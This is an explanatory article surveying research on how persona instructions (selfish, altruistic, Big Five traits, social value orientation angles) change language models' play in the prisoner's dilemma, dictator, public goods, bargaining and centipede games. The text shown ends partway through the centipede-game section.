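# Persona Instructions and How Language Models Cooperate, Compete and Exploit in Games

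## What is a persona instruction, and how do researchers measure its effect on play?

A persona instruction is text in a prompt that tells a language model what character, values or traits to adopt. It can be a sentence about selfishness or a page of personality scores. Since 2023, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have given models such instructions, had them play games in which players can help or exploit one another, and counted how often the models made each move.

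Persona instructions are partly of practical interest, because a few lines of text are an easy way to change how an agent acts on someone's behalf. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) points to shopping assistants that already make purchases for their users and to marketplaces where models negotiate on both sides. Games also have an advantage over conversation, because acting generously in a game can mean giving up points, whereas a model can describe itself as generous without giving up anything. But the points usually have no value outside the game, and most of the games end within about ten rounds.

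### Prompts and personas

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature makes the pick more or less random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The text it starts from is the prompt. Many chat models also take a system prompt, which a developer or experimenter places before the conversation to fix the model's role and rules. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), the system prompt contains the rules of the game and the aim of scoring as many points as possible. The model has no memory of the game beyond the prompt, so a script has to supply the record of earlier rounds each time.

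The persona usually comes before the rest of the prompt. In its simplest form, it is a sentence stating what the model cares about. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, told some models "You only care about your own payoff", others that they cared only about the two players' total payoff, and others that they cared only about fairness.

A trait profile is a longer kind of persona instruction. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) listed five personality traits, scored each out of 5, and described each score in a plain sentence. An agreeableness score of 1.0 came with "You are highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest", and a score of 5.0 came with a sentence about being highly cooperative and trusting.

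Other researchers simply list adjectives. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) uses "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic" for high agreeableness and "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile" for low agreeableness. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) introduces its list with the phrase "Words that describe you are".

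Some of these texts point to a particular move much more directly than others. The word "cooperative" in a profile strongly hints at which option to choose when the two options are named "Cooperate" and "Defect", as they were in Sakai and colleagues' study. Affonso replaced the option names with arbitrary letters such as J and F. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) wrote short character sketches (a ruthless equities trader, a selfless philanthropist) that never mention the payoffs, so that they could use the same sketch in more than one game.

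### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

In a single round, a player who cares only about points does better by defecting, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the opponent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The opponent faces the same choice, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does, are called social dilemmas.

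In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play several rounds and see each other's past moves, so defecting now can lose a player points later. If both know that round ten is the last, an argument called backward induction still favors defecting in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players defect there. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. The argument depends on each player expecting the other to reason the same way, and following it is a poor strategy against many actual opponents.

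In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, or picks between two ready-made divisions, and the other has to accept. Because the other player can't retaliate and there are no later rounds to consider, whatever the dictator gives away is a fairly direct sign of concern for the other player, or of obedience to a prompt that required it.

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Affonso's version four players each decide how many tokens, from 0 to 10, to put into a common pot. In the standard form of the game, where each player starts with 10 tokens, a player's payoff is

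payoff = 10 − own contribution + *m* × (sum of all contributions)

where *m* is the return that every player receives on each token in the pot. Affonso set *m* at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3. All three values are below 1, and that is why contributing nothing pays: a token in the pot costs its owner 1 and brings that owner back only *m*. Yet at *m* = 0.8 the same token brings the four players 3.2 between them. If everyone contributes 10, each ends with 32. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute in full ends with 34. If all four think of that, each ends with 10.

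Buyer-seller bargaining differs from other games because the players talk. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), the seller has an item that cost 40 units of the game's currency to make. If the buyer values it at 60, any price between 40 and 60 leaves both better off, and the haggling decides how they split the 20-unit gain. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a negotiation runs until the two sides either accept a price or break off. Bargaining has no single move that counts as cooperating, so researchers look at prices, each side's share of the gain and how often the players reach a deal. A persona can also affect the players' wording more than in other games, as when a disagreeable buyer in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) calls $50 for a remote control "quite steep".

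### Two ways of describing a player

Most of the trait-based personas draw on the Big Five, a model of human personality with five dimensions. Openness covers curiosity and creativity; conscientiousness covers organisation and responsibility; extraversion covers sociability and energy; neuroticism covers emotional instability and sensitivity to stress. Agreeableness, the most obviously relevant to these games, runs from antagonistic and distrustful to kind and cooperative. Psychologists measure the five traits with questionnaires such as the Big Five Inventory, which asks people to rate 44 statements from 1 to 5. A model's answers to such a questionnaire are its self-report. The adjective lists come from the same tradition, which holds that everyday language encodes the important differences between people. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language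 Models*, extended a standard set of 70 opposed adjectives to 104 and added qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", which let them request a trait at nine levels. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses adjectives because each is a typical marker of its trait, so a short string of them covers most of the trait.

Social value orientation (SVO) is narrower and more closely tied to the games. It is the weight a player puts on another's payoff relative to its own. Suppose a player with weight *w* tries to maximise its own payoff plus *w* times the other's. A selfish player has *w* = 0, a player who counts both equally has *w* = 1, and a competitive player, who will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's, has a negative *w*. Phelps and Russell describe a choice from a 2002 experiment on human subjects: take 600 and leave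 the other player 300, or take 500 and leave the other 700. The second option gives the player 100 less and the other 400 more, so a player prefers it if *w* is above one quarter. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player with *w* above two thirds prefers to cooperate whatever the opponent does. Psychologists usually express the weight as an angle. The fairness persona of Horton and colleagues does not fit on this scale because it concerns the gap between the payoffs, not their sum.

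### The standard experiment

Sakai and colleagues used a nearly standard design. For the baseline, they gave the model the rules, the payoffs and the number of rounds, but no persona. Then they ran the same game with a personality profile added. Since nothing else changed, they could attribute the difference in play to the profile. In further tests, they set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at the model's own questionnaire scores.

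The measured effect of a persona depends on the baseline. Fontana and colleagues criticise much early work for giving every model a persona, which pushes play towards behaviour the experimenter chose in advance and hides what the model does without one. Phelps and Russell's control group included both a blank prompt and "You are a helpful assistant", and the second is arguably a persona. The rules in Sakai and colleagues' study reminded every model that its objective was to get as many points as possible, even when its profile called for kindness. A small persona effect in such a design could mean that the model ignored the persona, or that it was influenced by both instructions.

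The opponent is usually fixed, meaning it is a short script that follows one rule whatever the model writes. The table lists the five fixed opponents that Sakai and colleagues used and the points that two simple strategies would earn against each over ten rounds.

| Fixed opponent | Rule | Cooperate in all ten rounds | Defect in all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates every round | 30 | 50 |
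| Always defect | Defects every round | 0 | 10 |
| Random | Picks either move by chance | 15 on average | 30 on average |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other's last move | 30 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other defects once, then always defects | 30 | 14 |

A scripted opponent makes results easier to interpret because, as Affonso notes, it follows the same rule for every model. When two language models play each other, a low cooperation rate could come from either of them, and one early defection can make both cooperate less. If neither ever defects, the experimenter never learns how either would respond to a defection. Against a script that always defects, a model earns exactly 1 point less each time it cooperates than it would by defecting. The share of rounds in which it keeps cooperating measures its exploitability.

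Scripted opponents are less realistic, since they cannot bargain, apologise or change their strategy. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, therefore ran matches against both scripted and unscripted opponents. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) takes a middle course, using a conversational partner that always has the same prompt. Studies also differ in what they tell the model about its opponent. Phelps and Russell told it that the partner was a person waiting in the next room, while the prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a companion study by Ye's team, states that the opponent follows a fixed policy. It is not clear that an altruistic character should make sacrifices for an opponent described that way.

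Because the model's choices are partly random, a single game is weak evidence of a persona's effect. Sakai and colleagues played 100 independent games of ten rounds, and Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times. Repetition averages out the randomness, but it cannot show whether a different wording of the same persona would have changed the result. Phelps and Russell addressed this by writing three versions of each persona and randomly varying details that should not matter, such as the options' labels and order, and whether the prompt was in capitals.

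Researchers then summarise the play with two numbers. The cooperation rate is the share of a player's moves that are cooperative, and the payoff is the number of points it collected. Researchers report both because the payoff from cooperating depends on the opponent. In the table, constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against tit-for-tat, but earns nothing against a constant defector. The cooperation rate also does not reflect the order of the moves. A model that cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five scores 50 per cent, and so does one that alternates. The *Split or Steal* study therefore adds a switch rate, which measures how readily a player changes its move from one round to the next.

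### Direction, size and reach

Suppose a model cooperates in 50 per cent of rounds at baseline and in 55 per cent with an altruistic persona. These figures support the claim that behaviour moved in the instructed direction, but not that it moved a long way or that it would change in the same way in other games and other models. A report that the persona "works" could mean any of these three things.

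A high cooperation rate from a model told to be selfish may mean that it failed to follow the persona or that it followed it cleverly, depending on the opponent. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, a perfectly selfish player does best by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, which earns 32 points with a cooperation rate of 90 per cent. Phelps and Russell conjectured that selfish personas would play somewhat like this, building trust in order to exploit it, but the hypothesis they tested was that these personas would cooperate minimally with every partner.

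Serapio-García and colleagues checked whether questionnaire scores rose with the requested level of a trait, and separately measured how far apart the scores were at the lowest and highest levels. A model whose score rose steadily from 2.9 to 3.1 in nine steps would pass the first check perfectly, but the second would show a difference of only 0.2 points out of a possible 4. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), which concerns rewriting text rather than games, separates moving too much or too little in the requested direction from changes that nobody requested. The same distinction applies to games, where a persona meant to make a model a better partner may also make it keep cooperating with a player who always defects.

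Only some personas make clear how much a model's play should change. Horton and colleagues could work out which division a player who cares only about its own payoff would pick, and compare the model's choice with that. "Kind, warm, trusting" doesn't imply a specific cooperation rate, so for adjective lists and trait scores researchers usually compare the model's play with the baseline or with its play under the opposite persona. If the baseline cooperation rate is already near 100 per cent, a kind persona can barely raise it.

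A result from one game and one model is evidence only about that game and that model. When Ye and colleagues changed a persona's layout but not its content, cooperation shifted greatly in GPT-5.2 and hardly at all in DeepSeek-V3.2. They hold that a claim about "LLM agents" in general needs evidence from several leading models, but many studies in this field test only one or two.

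## Do models told to be selfish, competitive or altruistic play that way?

A model with a selfish persona usually gives less and defects more than the same model with a generous one. The size of the difference varies widely between models and games, and may also depend on what other goals the prompt gives the model.

### The first tests

The original January 2023 version of the study by Horton and colleagues had GPT-3 play six dictator games that economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had designed for human subjects. In each game, the dictator chose between two options labelled "Left" and "Right". The most capable GPT-3 model in the study, text-davinci-003, almost always followed the one-sentence preference it was given. When told "You only care about your own payoff", it took the larger sum for itself whenever the two sums differed. When told to care only about the total payoff, it always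 chose the larger total.

The fairness sentence failed in one game out of six. In that game, the dictator could either take 200 and leave the other player 800, or leave both with nothing. The model chose the unequal split over the equal outcome, which would have forfeited all 1,000.

The weaker GPT-3 models chose "Left" whichever of the three preferences they were given. "Left" was generally the selfish option, so testing only the selfish instruction would have made the models look obedient. Their choices under the other two instructions showed that they were ignoring the instruction.

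For the February 2026 revision, Horton and colleagues reran the games on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model, with 100 plays of each game per persona. At baseline, Llama-3-70B leaned towards the selfish options and the other three towards the larger total. Adding a preference sentence to the prompt overrode most of the differences between models, and all four did almost exactly what the sentence implied. There were a few exceptions, such as Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek also refusing to throw away the 1,000.

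These are about the easiest value instructions a model could get. Each instruction specifies the quantity that matters, the options list the amounts, and nobody responds to the model's choice. Only a prompt that gave an exact weight for the other player's payoff, as in social value orientation (SVO) experiments, would be more explicit.

In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) tried looser wording in games with a live opponent. Phelps and Russell describe an early version with GPT-3.5, in which one prompt listed "social preferences" among the player's features and the other left them out. In the December 2023 version, each GPT-4 player was told to pretend to be a human with three features: "payoff maximization", "strategic thinking", and either "fairness concern" or "selfishness".

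Each pairing of these players then played a five-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times. Two fair players cooperated in 99 per cent of their moves, and two selfish players in 9 per cent. When a fair player met a selfish one, they cooperated in 19 per cent of their combined moves.

The round-by-round moves explain the low figure for mixed pairs. Fair players nearly always cooperated in the first round, and selfish players mostly defected. After a fair player cooperated and the other player defected, the fair player cooperated again only about 2 per cent of the time. But after defecting against a cooperator, a fair player went back to cooperating 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a selfish player. GPT-4 played "fairness concern" as something close to tit-for-tat, which is hard to exploit for long.

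The selfish players all had "payoff maximization" in their prompts, but they did badly by that standard. Mutual cooperation paid $200 each, mutual defection paid $100 each, and a lone defector got $300 while the cooperator got nothing. At the cooperation rates Guo reports, a fair player with a fair partner earned about $199 a round, and a selfish player with a selfish partner earned about $109.

The players also wrote a reason for each move. In the first four rounds, more than 95 per cent of the reasons for cooperating mentioned building a reputation, and fewer than 20 per cent showed concern for the other player. These explanations are weak evidence of what produced a move, and GPT-4 itself sorted them. In the last round, however, when a reputation no longer helps, some players wrote that defecting might make the other player defect in that same round. This is impossible when both choose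 at once, so some of the 99 per cent cooperation came from a mistake rather than from fairness.

Guo found an effect in the same direction in the ultimatum game, a dictator game in which the second player can refuse the offer, leaving both players with nothing. Out of $100, fair proposers offered around $40 and selfish ones around $30. Fair responders refused 18 per cent of the selfish proposers' offers, and selfish responders refused 5 per cent.

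### Fifteen characters and four scripted partners

The fullest test of plain value words, such as "selfish" and "altruistic", is still Phelps and Russell's 2023 study, which they revised in July 2024 and published in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in 2025. All its results come from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

Each of the four persona groups (altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish) had three character sketches. One altruist was "a compassionate social worker, focused on supporting the most vulnerable members of society". One competitor was "a fiercely competitive athlete, driven by the desire to win at any cost". The selfish group included "a calculating politician who seeks power and influence by any means necessary". The control group had three neutral prompts.

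Each sketch then appeared with 30 random combinations of incidental details, such as the partner's pronoun or whether the model had to explain its choices. Each pairing of a sketch and a combination counted as one participant, for a total of 450, with 90 in each group. Every participant played on three versions of GPT-3.5, from March, June and November 2023, and at two temperatures.

The prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds. Mutual cooperation paid $5 each, mutual defection paid $3 each, and a lone defector got $7 while the cooperator got nothing. The options had neutral names such as "Project One" and "Project Two". Each participant met four scripted partners: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that played tit-for-tat, and a hostile version that defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. In the dictator game, the participant chose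 one of five amounts to give away.

| Group | Prisoner's dilemma: mean share of cooperative moves | Dictator game: mean share of the money given |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The groups ranked in the same order in both games, the order most people would expect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the hostile personas changed play more than the kind ones did. The competitive group was 22 points below the control group, and the altruistic group was 11 points above it. In the dictator game, the control group gave little, so giving had more room to rise than to fall.

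The two columns measure different things. In the dictator game an even split scores 0.5, and a player scores 1 only by giving everything away. Phelps and Russell take the higher figures in the prisoner's dilemma as support for their prediction that repeated games lead to more cooperation, but the different scoring makes that comparison doubtful.

The altruists seem less selfless than their prompts describe. Most of their gifts were exactly half the money, which is what a fair person would give, and we might expect a "selfless philanthropist" to give more. However, one of the three altruists was an environmentalist committed to protecting the planet, and it isn't obvious why such a person would give money to an investment partner.

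About a tenth of the planned prisoner's dilemma games are missing from the analysis because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. The share missing ranged from roughly 4 per cent in the cooperative group to 15 per cent in the control group. The missing games are probably too few to change the order of the groups, but the smaller gaps, such as the one between cooperative and control, are less certain.

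### The predictions that failed

Phelps and Russell stated ten hypotheses and count three as clearly supported, four as partly supported and three as rejected. One rejected hypothesis was that the three versions of GPT-3.5 would play alike. The other two concern how personas respond to their partners.

In the March and June versions, selfish personas cooperated more with partners who cooperated, although they had been predicted to cooperate as little as possible with everyone. In the November version, the partner made no significant difference. Selfish personas also cooperated more than competitive ones in all three versions, again contrary to prediction.

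This may not be a failure to be selfish, since a selfish player has good reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat until the last round. A clearer sign of selfishness would be cooperating less with a partner who never retaliates, and the June version shows a hint of this. For selfish personas, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with tit-for-tat as with the constant cooperator, and for competitive personas they were about twice as high. The other three groups treated the two partners alike. But neither of the other versions shows a significant difference, so the June result may not mean much.

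The remaining rejected hypothesis was that cooperative personas would behave roughly like tit-for-tat. They did cooperate more with partners who opened with cooperation, but they cooperated about as often with the constant defector as with hostile tit-for-tat. A real tit-for-tat player would cooperate only in the first of six rounds against the constant defector, but in three of six against hostile tit-for-tat, because the two players would alternate as each copied the other's last move. The cooperative personas seem to have reacted to the opening defection without taking into account that hostile tit-for-tat could cooperate afterwards.

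Altruistic personas were supposed to cooperate whatever the partner did. In the two earlier versions, they cooperated noticeably less with partners who opened with a defection. In the November version, they cooperated in at least three-quarters of rounds with every partner, including the one that always defected. They played the role better, which Phelps and Russell read as a better grasp of altruism, but they were also highly exploitable.

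### Why the dictator game separates the groups better

In the dictator game, the selfish and competitive groups gave almost nothing and the typical altruist gave half. The groups overlapped much more in the prisoner's dilemma. There, the standard deviation within each group (a measure of how much its members varied) was between 0.37 and 0.39, larger than the 0.33 gap between the highest and lowest group means. In the dictator game, that gap was 0.41 and the standard deviations were between 0.15 and 0.27.

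Some of the spread in the prisoner's dilemma arises because the four partners invite quite different play. A deeper problem is that very different motives can lead to the same moves in a repeated game. A player that cared only about its own earnings and knew which script it faced would never cooperate with the constant cooperator or the constant defector, but with either kind of tit-for-tat it would cooperate five times and then defect. Over the four partners, that is 10 cooperative moves out of 24, a rate of 0.42, which is close to the selfish group's mean of 0.41.

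A player who followed tit-for-tat against the same four partners would cooperate 16 times out of 24, a rate of 0.67. The altruistic group's mean was the same, although an unconditional altruist would cooperate every time.

These matches are coincidences. The selfish personas, for instance, sometimes cooperated even with the constant defector, which no well-informed selfish player would do. But the matches show that an average over several partners is weak evidence of whether a persona "worked". A gift in the dictator game is much easier to interpret, since the giver can't get anything in return.

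### When the prompt also says to earn money

In the prisoner's dilemma, every participant's prompt, including the philanthropist's, contained the line "The object is to earn as much money as possible." The dictator game's version was blunter: "The object is to earn money for yourself." Both prompts later told the model to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier", but neither explained what to do if the role and the object conflicted.

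Selfish personas never conflict with the goal of earning money. Altruistic personas always conflict with it in the dictator game, because players lose every dollar they give away. In the prisoner's dilemma, whether altruism conflicts with earning money depends on the partner. A player earns the most by cooperating until the last round with a tit-for-tat partner and by never cooperating with a constant defector.

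This leaves more than one explanation for why the altruists in the earlier versions held back when a partner opened with a defection. GPT-3.5 may have treated altruism as kindness towards people who deserve it. Or it may have interpreted altruism well enough but also given some weight to the money line. Phelps and Russell had no group that played without that line, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

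The control group has the same problem, because GPT-3.5 was told to earn money for itself there too. It gave 18 per cent on average, and might have given more without that instruction. Comparing a persona with the control group therefore shows how far the persona moved a model that already had a selfish goal. A remedy is to run every persona with and without the money instruction, and perhaps also to vary whether the persona or the money instruction comes last.

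The conflict may help explain why the one-sentence preferences used by Horton and colleagues worked so well. Their persona was the objective, so it did not compete with a separate instruction to make money. But their models were newer and their games simpler, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Twenty characters in *Split or Steal*

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) removes most of this conflict. Its prompt lists the payoffs without telling the model to maximise them, and ends the character description with "Decide based on who you are, not what seems fair." In this game, Split means cooperate and Steal means defect, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

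The 20 personas are short life stories. Pedro is a car salesman who is always thinking of his own gain, Francisco is a retired fisherman who gives more than he receives, and Marta is an athlete who trains to win. Ministral 3 (3B), Phi-4 (14B), Gemma 3 (12B) and Gemma 4 (e4b) each played every persona at two temperature settings, for a total of 160 sessions of 15 rounds. All four are open models small enough to run on a personal computer, and well below the leading models of 2026. In each round, the model exchanged a few sentences in European Portuguese with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini, and then both chose their moves.

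Both players split in about 74 per cent of rounds. In fewer than 11 per cent, one player stole while the other split. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 chose Split in every round of most sessions, at either temperature, even though a quarter of the personas were self-interested characters like Pedro. The two Gemma models varied more. Some of their sessions looked like tit-for-tat, and others like grim trigger.

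Personas did make some difference. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort them into five groups by likely Big Five traits. Characters built on trust or duty cooperated most consistently, and self-interested ones stole more, but mutual splitting was still the most common outcome in every group. Since Phi-4 and Ministral 3 hardly varied, most of the differences between groups presumably come from the Gemma models.

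Surprisingly, the "Analytical" group stole most often from a cooperating partner. Its only two personas were an emotionally detached philosophy student and an economics student who loves risk, and neither description mentions selfishness. The group had just 16 sessions, so the result could easily come from incidental details of those two life stories. The grouping also hides Marta, the one plainly competitive character, among the "Principled" personas, who cooperated a great deal.

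The partner adds to the uncertainty. It had no strategy in its prompt and seems to have been friendly by default, so many personas had little reason to retaliate or protect themselves. Ministral 3 also often broke the rules by announcing its decision at the end of its message, so the partner could respond to it. Language may matter too. The *Split or Steal* paper cites 2025 work by Proverbio and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in five languages. They found that the language of the prompt could change a model's strategy, and that cooperative and selfish personalities changed defection rates, though not always as game theory would predict.

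In *Split or Steal*, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of persona. The evidence is that two of the four models played almost uniformly, but the study does not calculate how much of the variation is due to each factor. In the dictator games of Horton and colleagues, by contrast, the models differed at baseline but behaved alike once given the same one-sentence persona. Part of the reason may be that those models were larger. But the instruction "You only care about your own payoff" also settles the choice, whereas a life story does not. A self-interested car salesman could still decide, over 15 rounds with a friendly stranger, that splitting serves his interests.

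## Can a model follow an exact weight on another player's payoff?

Selfish and altruistic personas sit near the two ends of a scale, and many people would want an agent acting for them to be somewhere in between. A numerical weight on the other player's payoff could specify the exact point. Psychologists have a standard way to measure this weight in people, and researchers have tried assigning weights to language models. The models can tell a low weight from a high one and usually play accordingly, but the evidence that they can follow an exact weight is much weaker.

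### Six choices and an angle

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the standard instrument, the SVO Slider Measure. You make six choices about how to split points with another person. In the versions that researchers give to language models, each choice has nine possible splits. In one choice, the splits range from 100 points for you and 50 for the other person to the reverse. In another, you always get 85 points and choose how many the other person gets, from 15 to 85.

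The score depends on the average amount the person kept and the average amount the other person received:

SVO angle = arctan[(average for other − 50) ÷ (average for self − 50)]

The ends of the six ranges lie on a circle centred on 50 points for each person, so the formula subtracts 50 from both averages to measure the angle from that centre. Someone who always chooses the biggest lead over the other person keeps 90 points on average and gives the other 38.3. Subtracting 50 gives 40 and −11.7, and so an angle of −16.26 degrees. Without the subtraction, the angle would be about 23 degrees, and a spiteful person would look mildly generous.

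Murphy and colleagues worked out the scores of four ideal types and put the boundaries between bands halfway between neighbouring types.

| Band | Range of angles | Score of a perfectly consistent player |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | −16.26° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | 61.39° |

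The individualistic type has a range of scores because a purely selfish person has no reason to prefer any option when their own share is always 85.

People's scores are very stable. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, their two sets of angles correlated at 0.915, and 41 people stayed in the same band. But the angle predicts behaviour only loosely. In a separate group of 100 people, it correlated at 0.239 with cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* also reports only moderate agreement between the Slider and another widely used SVO test, so measurement of the trait is less settled than the retest figure suggests.

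### From an angle to a move

To predict a move, we need to turn the angle into a rule for comparing outcomes. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) notes that a weighted sum of the two players' rewards can describe most versions of SVO in the literature. With an angle, the sum is

utility = cos(angle) × own payoff + sin(angle) × other's payoff

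The tangent of the angle is the weight *w* a player puts on the other's payoff relative to its own. At 0 degrees only the player's own payoff counts, at 45 degrees both count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other's counts.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating against a cooperator gives both players 3, while defecting gives the player 5 and the other nothing. Cooperating is better if 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ > 5 cos θ, which is true when the angle θ is above 33.7 degrees (tan θ > 2/3). Against a defector, cooperating gives the player nothing and the other 5, while defecting gives both 1, so cooperating is better when θ is above 14.0 degrees (tan θ > 1/4).

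A player at 25 degrees falls in the prosocial band, but it should defect against a cooperator, because defecting gives it a utility of 4.53 and cooperating only 3.99. Against a defector it should cooperate, for a utility of 2.11 instead of 1.33. This counterintuitive pattern arises because cooperating with a defector lowers the player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. A model instructed to play at 25 degrees would therefore be correct to defect against a cooperator, but a researcher who counted only cooperative moves would probably record a failure.

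Since both players move at once, the player also has to guess what the other will do. At 25 degrees, it should cooperate only if it thinks the other's chance of cooperating is below about 59 per cent. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that players outside the laboratory can rarely know exactly how altruistic the other player is, so a theory of cooperation can't rely on altruism alone.

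All of this assumes linear utility and a single round. A player who dislikes unequal outcomes would have another reason not to take 5 and leave the other player with nothing. In a repeated game, even a selfish player may cooperate for a while.

A Slider score is also not the same as the angle in the utility formula. A player with linear utility always prefers one end of a range to the middle, so its score moves in jumps. Any true angle from about 23 to 45 degrees produces the same six choices and a score of 37.09, while any angle from just above 0 to about 22 degrees produces a score of 7.82. The Slider ranks people well, but it can't show the exact weight they put on another player's payoff.

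### Aiming for a target angle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used the Slider to test whether eight models could match a target orientation. The models included GPT-4, Claude and several open models with 13 billion parameters.

The researchers had each model describe a person with, for example, an altruistic value system, and then told it to pretend to be that person, without giving it an angle to aim for. In one version of the test, the model also wrote its own goal for the task. It then answered the six Slider questions, and the researchers compared the resulting angle with a target: 57.15 degrees for altruistic, 45 for prosocial, 0 for individualistic and −12.04 for competitive.

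GPT-4 came closest on all four values, and Claude was generally second. Nearly all the models did well on the prosocial target and worse on the altruistic and competitive ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages strong personal values such as competitiveness, and that balanced choices take less reasoning.

One of their sample conversations supports the second explanation. A model playing an altruist faced the choice in which its own share is always 85, so it could give the other person 85 at no cost. It chose 85 for itself and 50 for the other, but explained that it was "allocating 85 coins to the other participant", so it had mixed up the two columns. One conversation is little evidence of how often this happened, but it shows that a model can score badly without being reluctant to be altruistic.

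The targets for altruism and competition are slightly off because Zhang and colleagues set them at the edges of the bands. A model that made all six altruistic choices would have missed its target by about 4 degrees. More importantly, the test had no opponent. A model could pass by matching splits to the word "altruistic", even if it couldn't predict what an altruist would do in a game.

### Two centipede games

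In October 2026, Saponara, Abels and colleagues tested that next step in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, using the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had already given agents an SVO angle in Port of Mars, a group game.

Two players share a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, for up to six turns. A player who chooses Take ends the game with 75 per cent of the pot and leaves the other player 25 per cent. A player who chooses Pass hands the decision to the other. If the player on the sixth turn passes, both get nothing in the "zero-end" game and 140 points each in the "fair-end" game.

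Backward induction gives the same answer for both. On the last turn, Take gives 180 points and Pass gives at most 140, so a selfish player takes. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier turn leads a selfish player to take on the first turn, which ends the game with 30 points for one player and 10 for the other.

People do not play like this. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) recruited 164 people for the zero-end game and 162 for the fair-end game, with small real payments. Zero-end games mostly stopped on the second or third turn. Fair-end games tended either to stop very early or to reach the end, and the fair ending raised the chance of reaching the end by about 24 percentage points.

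Everyone had taken the Slider test beforehand. Pairs with no prosocial player stopped at turn 2.92 on average, and pairs with two prosocial players stopped at turn 3.43 (counting a game that nobody stopped as 7). SVO is therefore only modestly linked to how people play, and a model that copied this link exactly would also show a modest effect.

### Playing from a stranger's profile

The eight models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. All of them ran without reasoning, meaning that they answered without writing out any working first. This let the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option. Each model faced the six decisions separately and without an opponent, with the earlier passes already filled in. Saponara and colleagues then calculated from the answers where a game would end.

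With no profile, the models differed widely. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma-4-31B and the smaller Qwen took at nearly every turn. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn of the fair-end game, while the later GPT-5.4 took from the third turn on. Most models played the two games similarly, although the different endings had changed people's play considerably.

The researchers then gave each model the 56 different SVO profiles found in the human sample, one at a time. The prompt listed the person's six choices, the resulting angle and the name of the band, and told the model to act accordingly. In one version the model was a participant, and in another it was an expert predicting what such a participant would do. To compare the results with the human sample, they averaged over the profiles, giving more weight to common ones.

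The error is the average gap between a model's probability of taking and the human probability. With the profiles, it fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. The average reduction per model was 25 per cent in the first game and 36 per cent in the second.

Saponara and colleagues also pooled the data from all eight models and both kinds of prompt, and fitted a curve for each turn that gives the probability of Take at any angle. The table shows the fitted probabilities at 8 degrees, close to the score of a consistently selfish person, and at 37 degrees, close to that of a consistently prosocial one.

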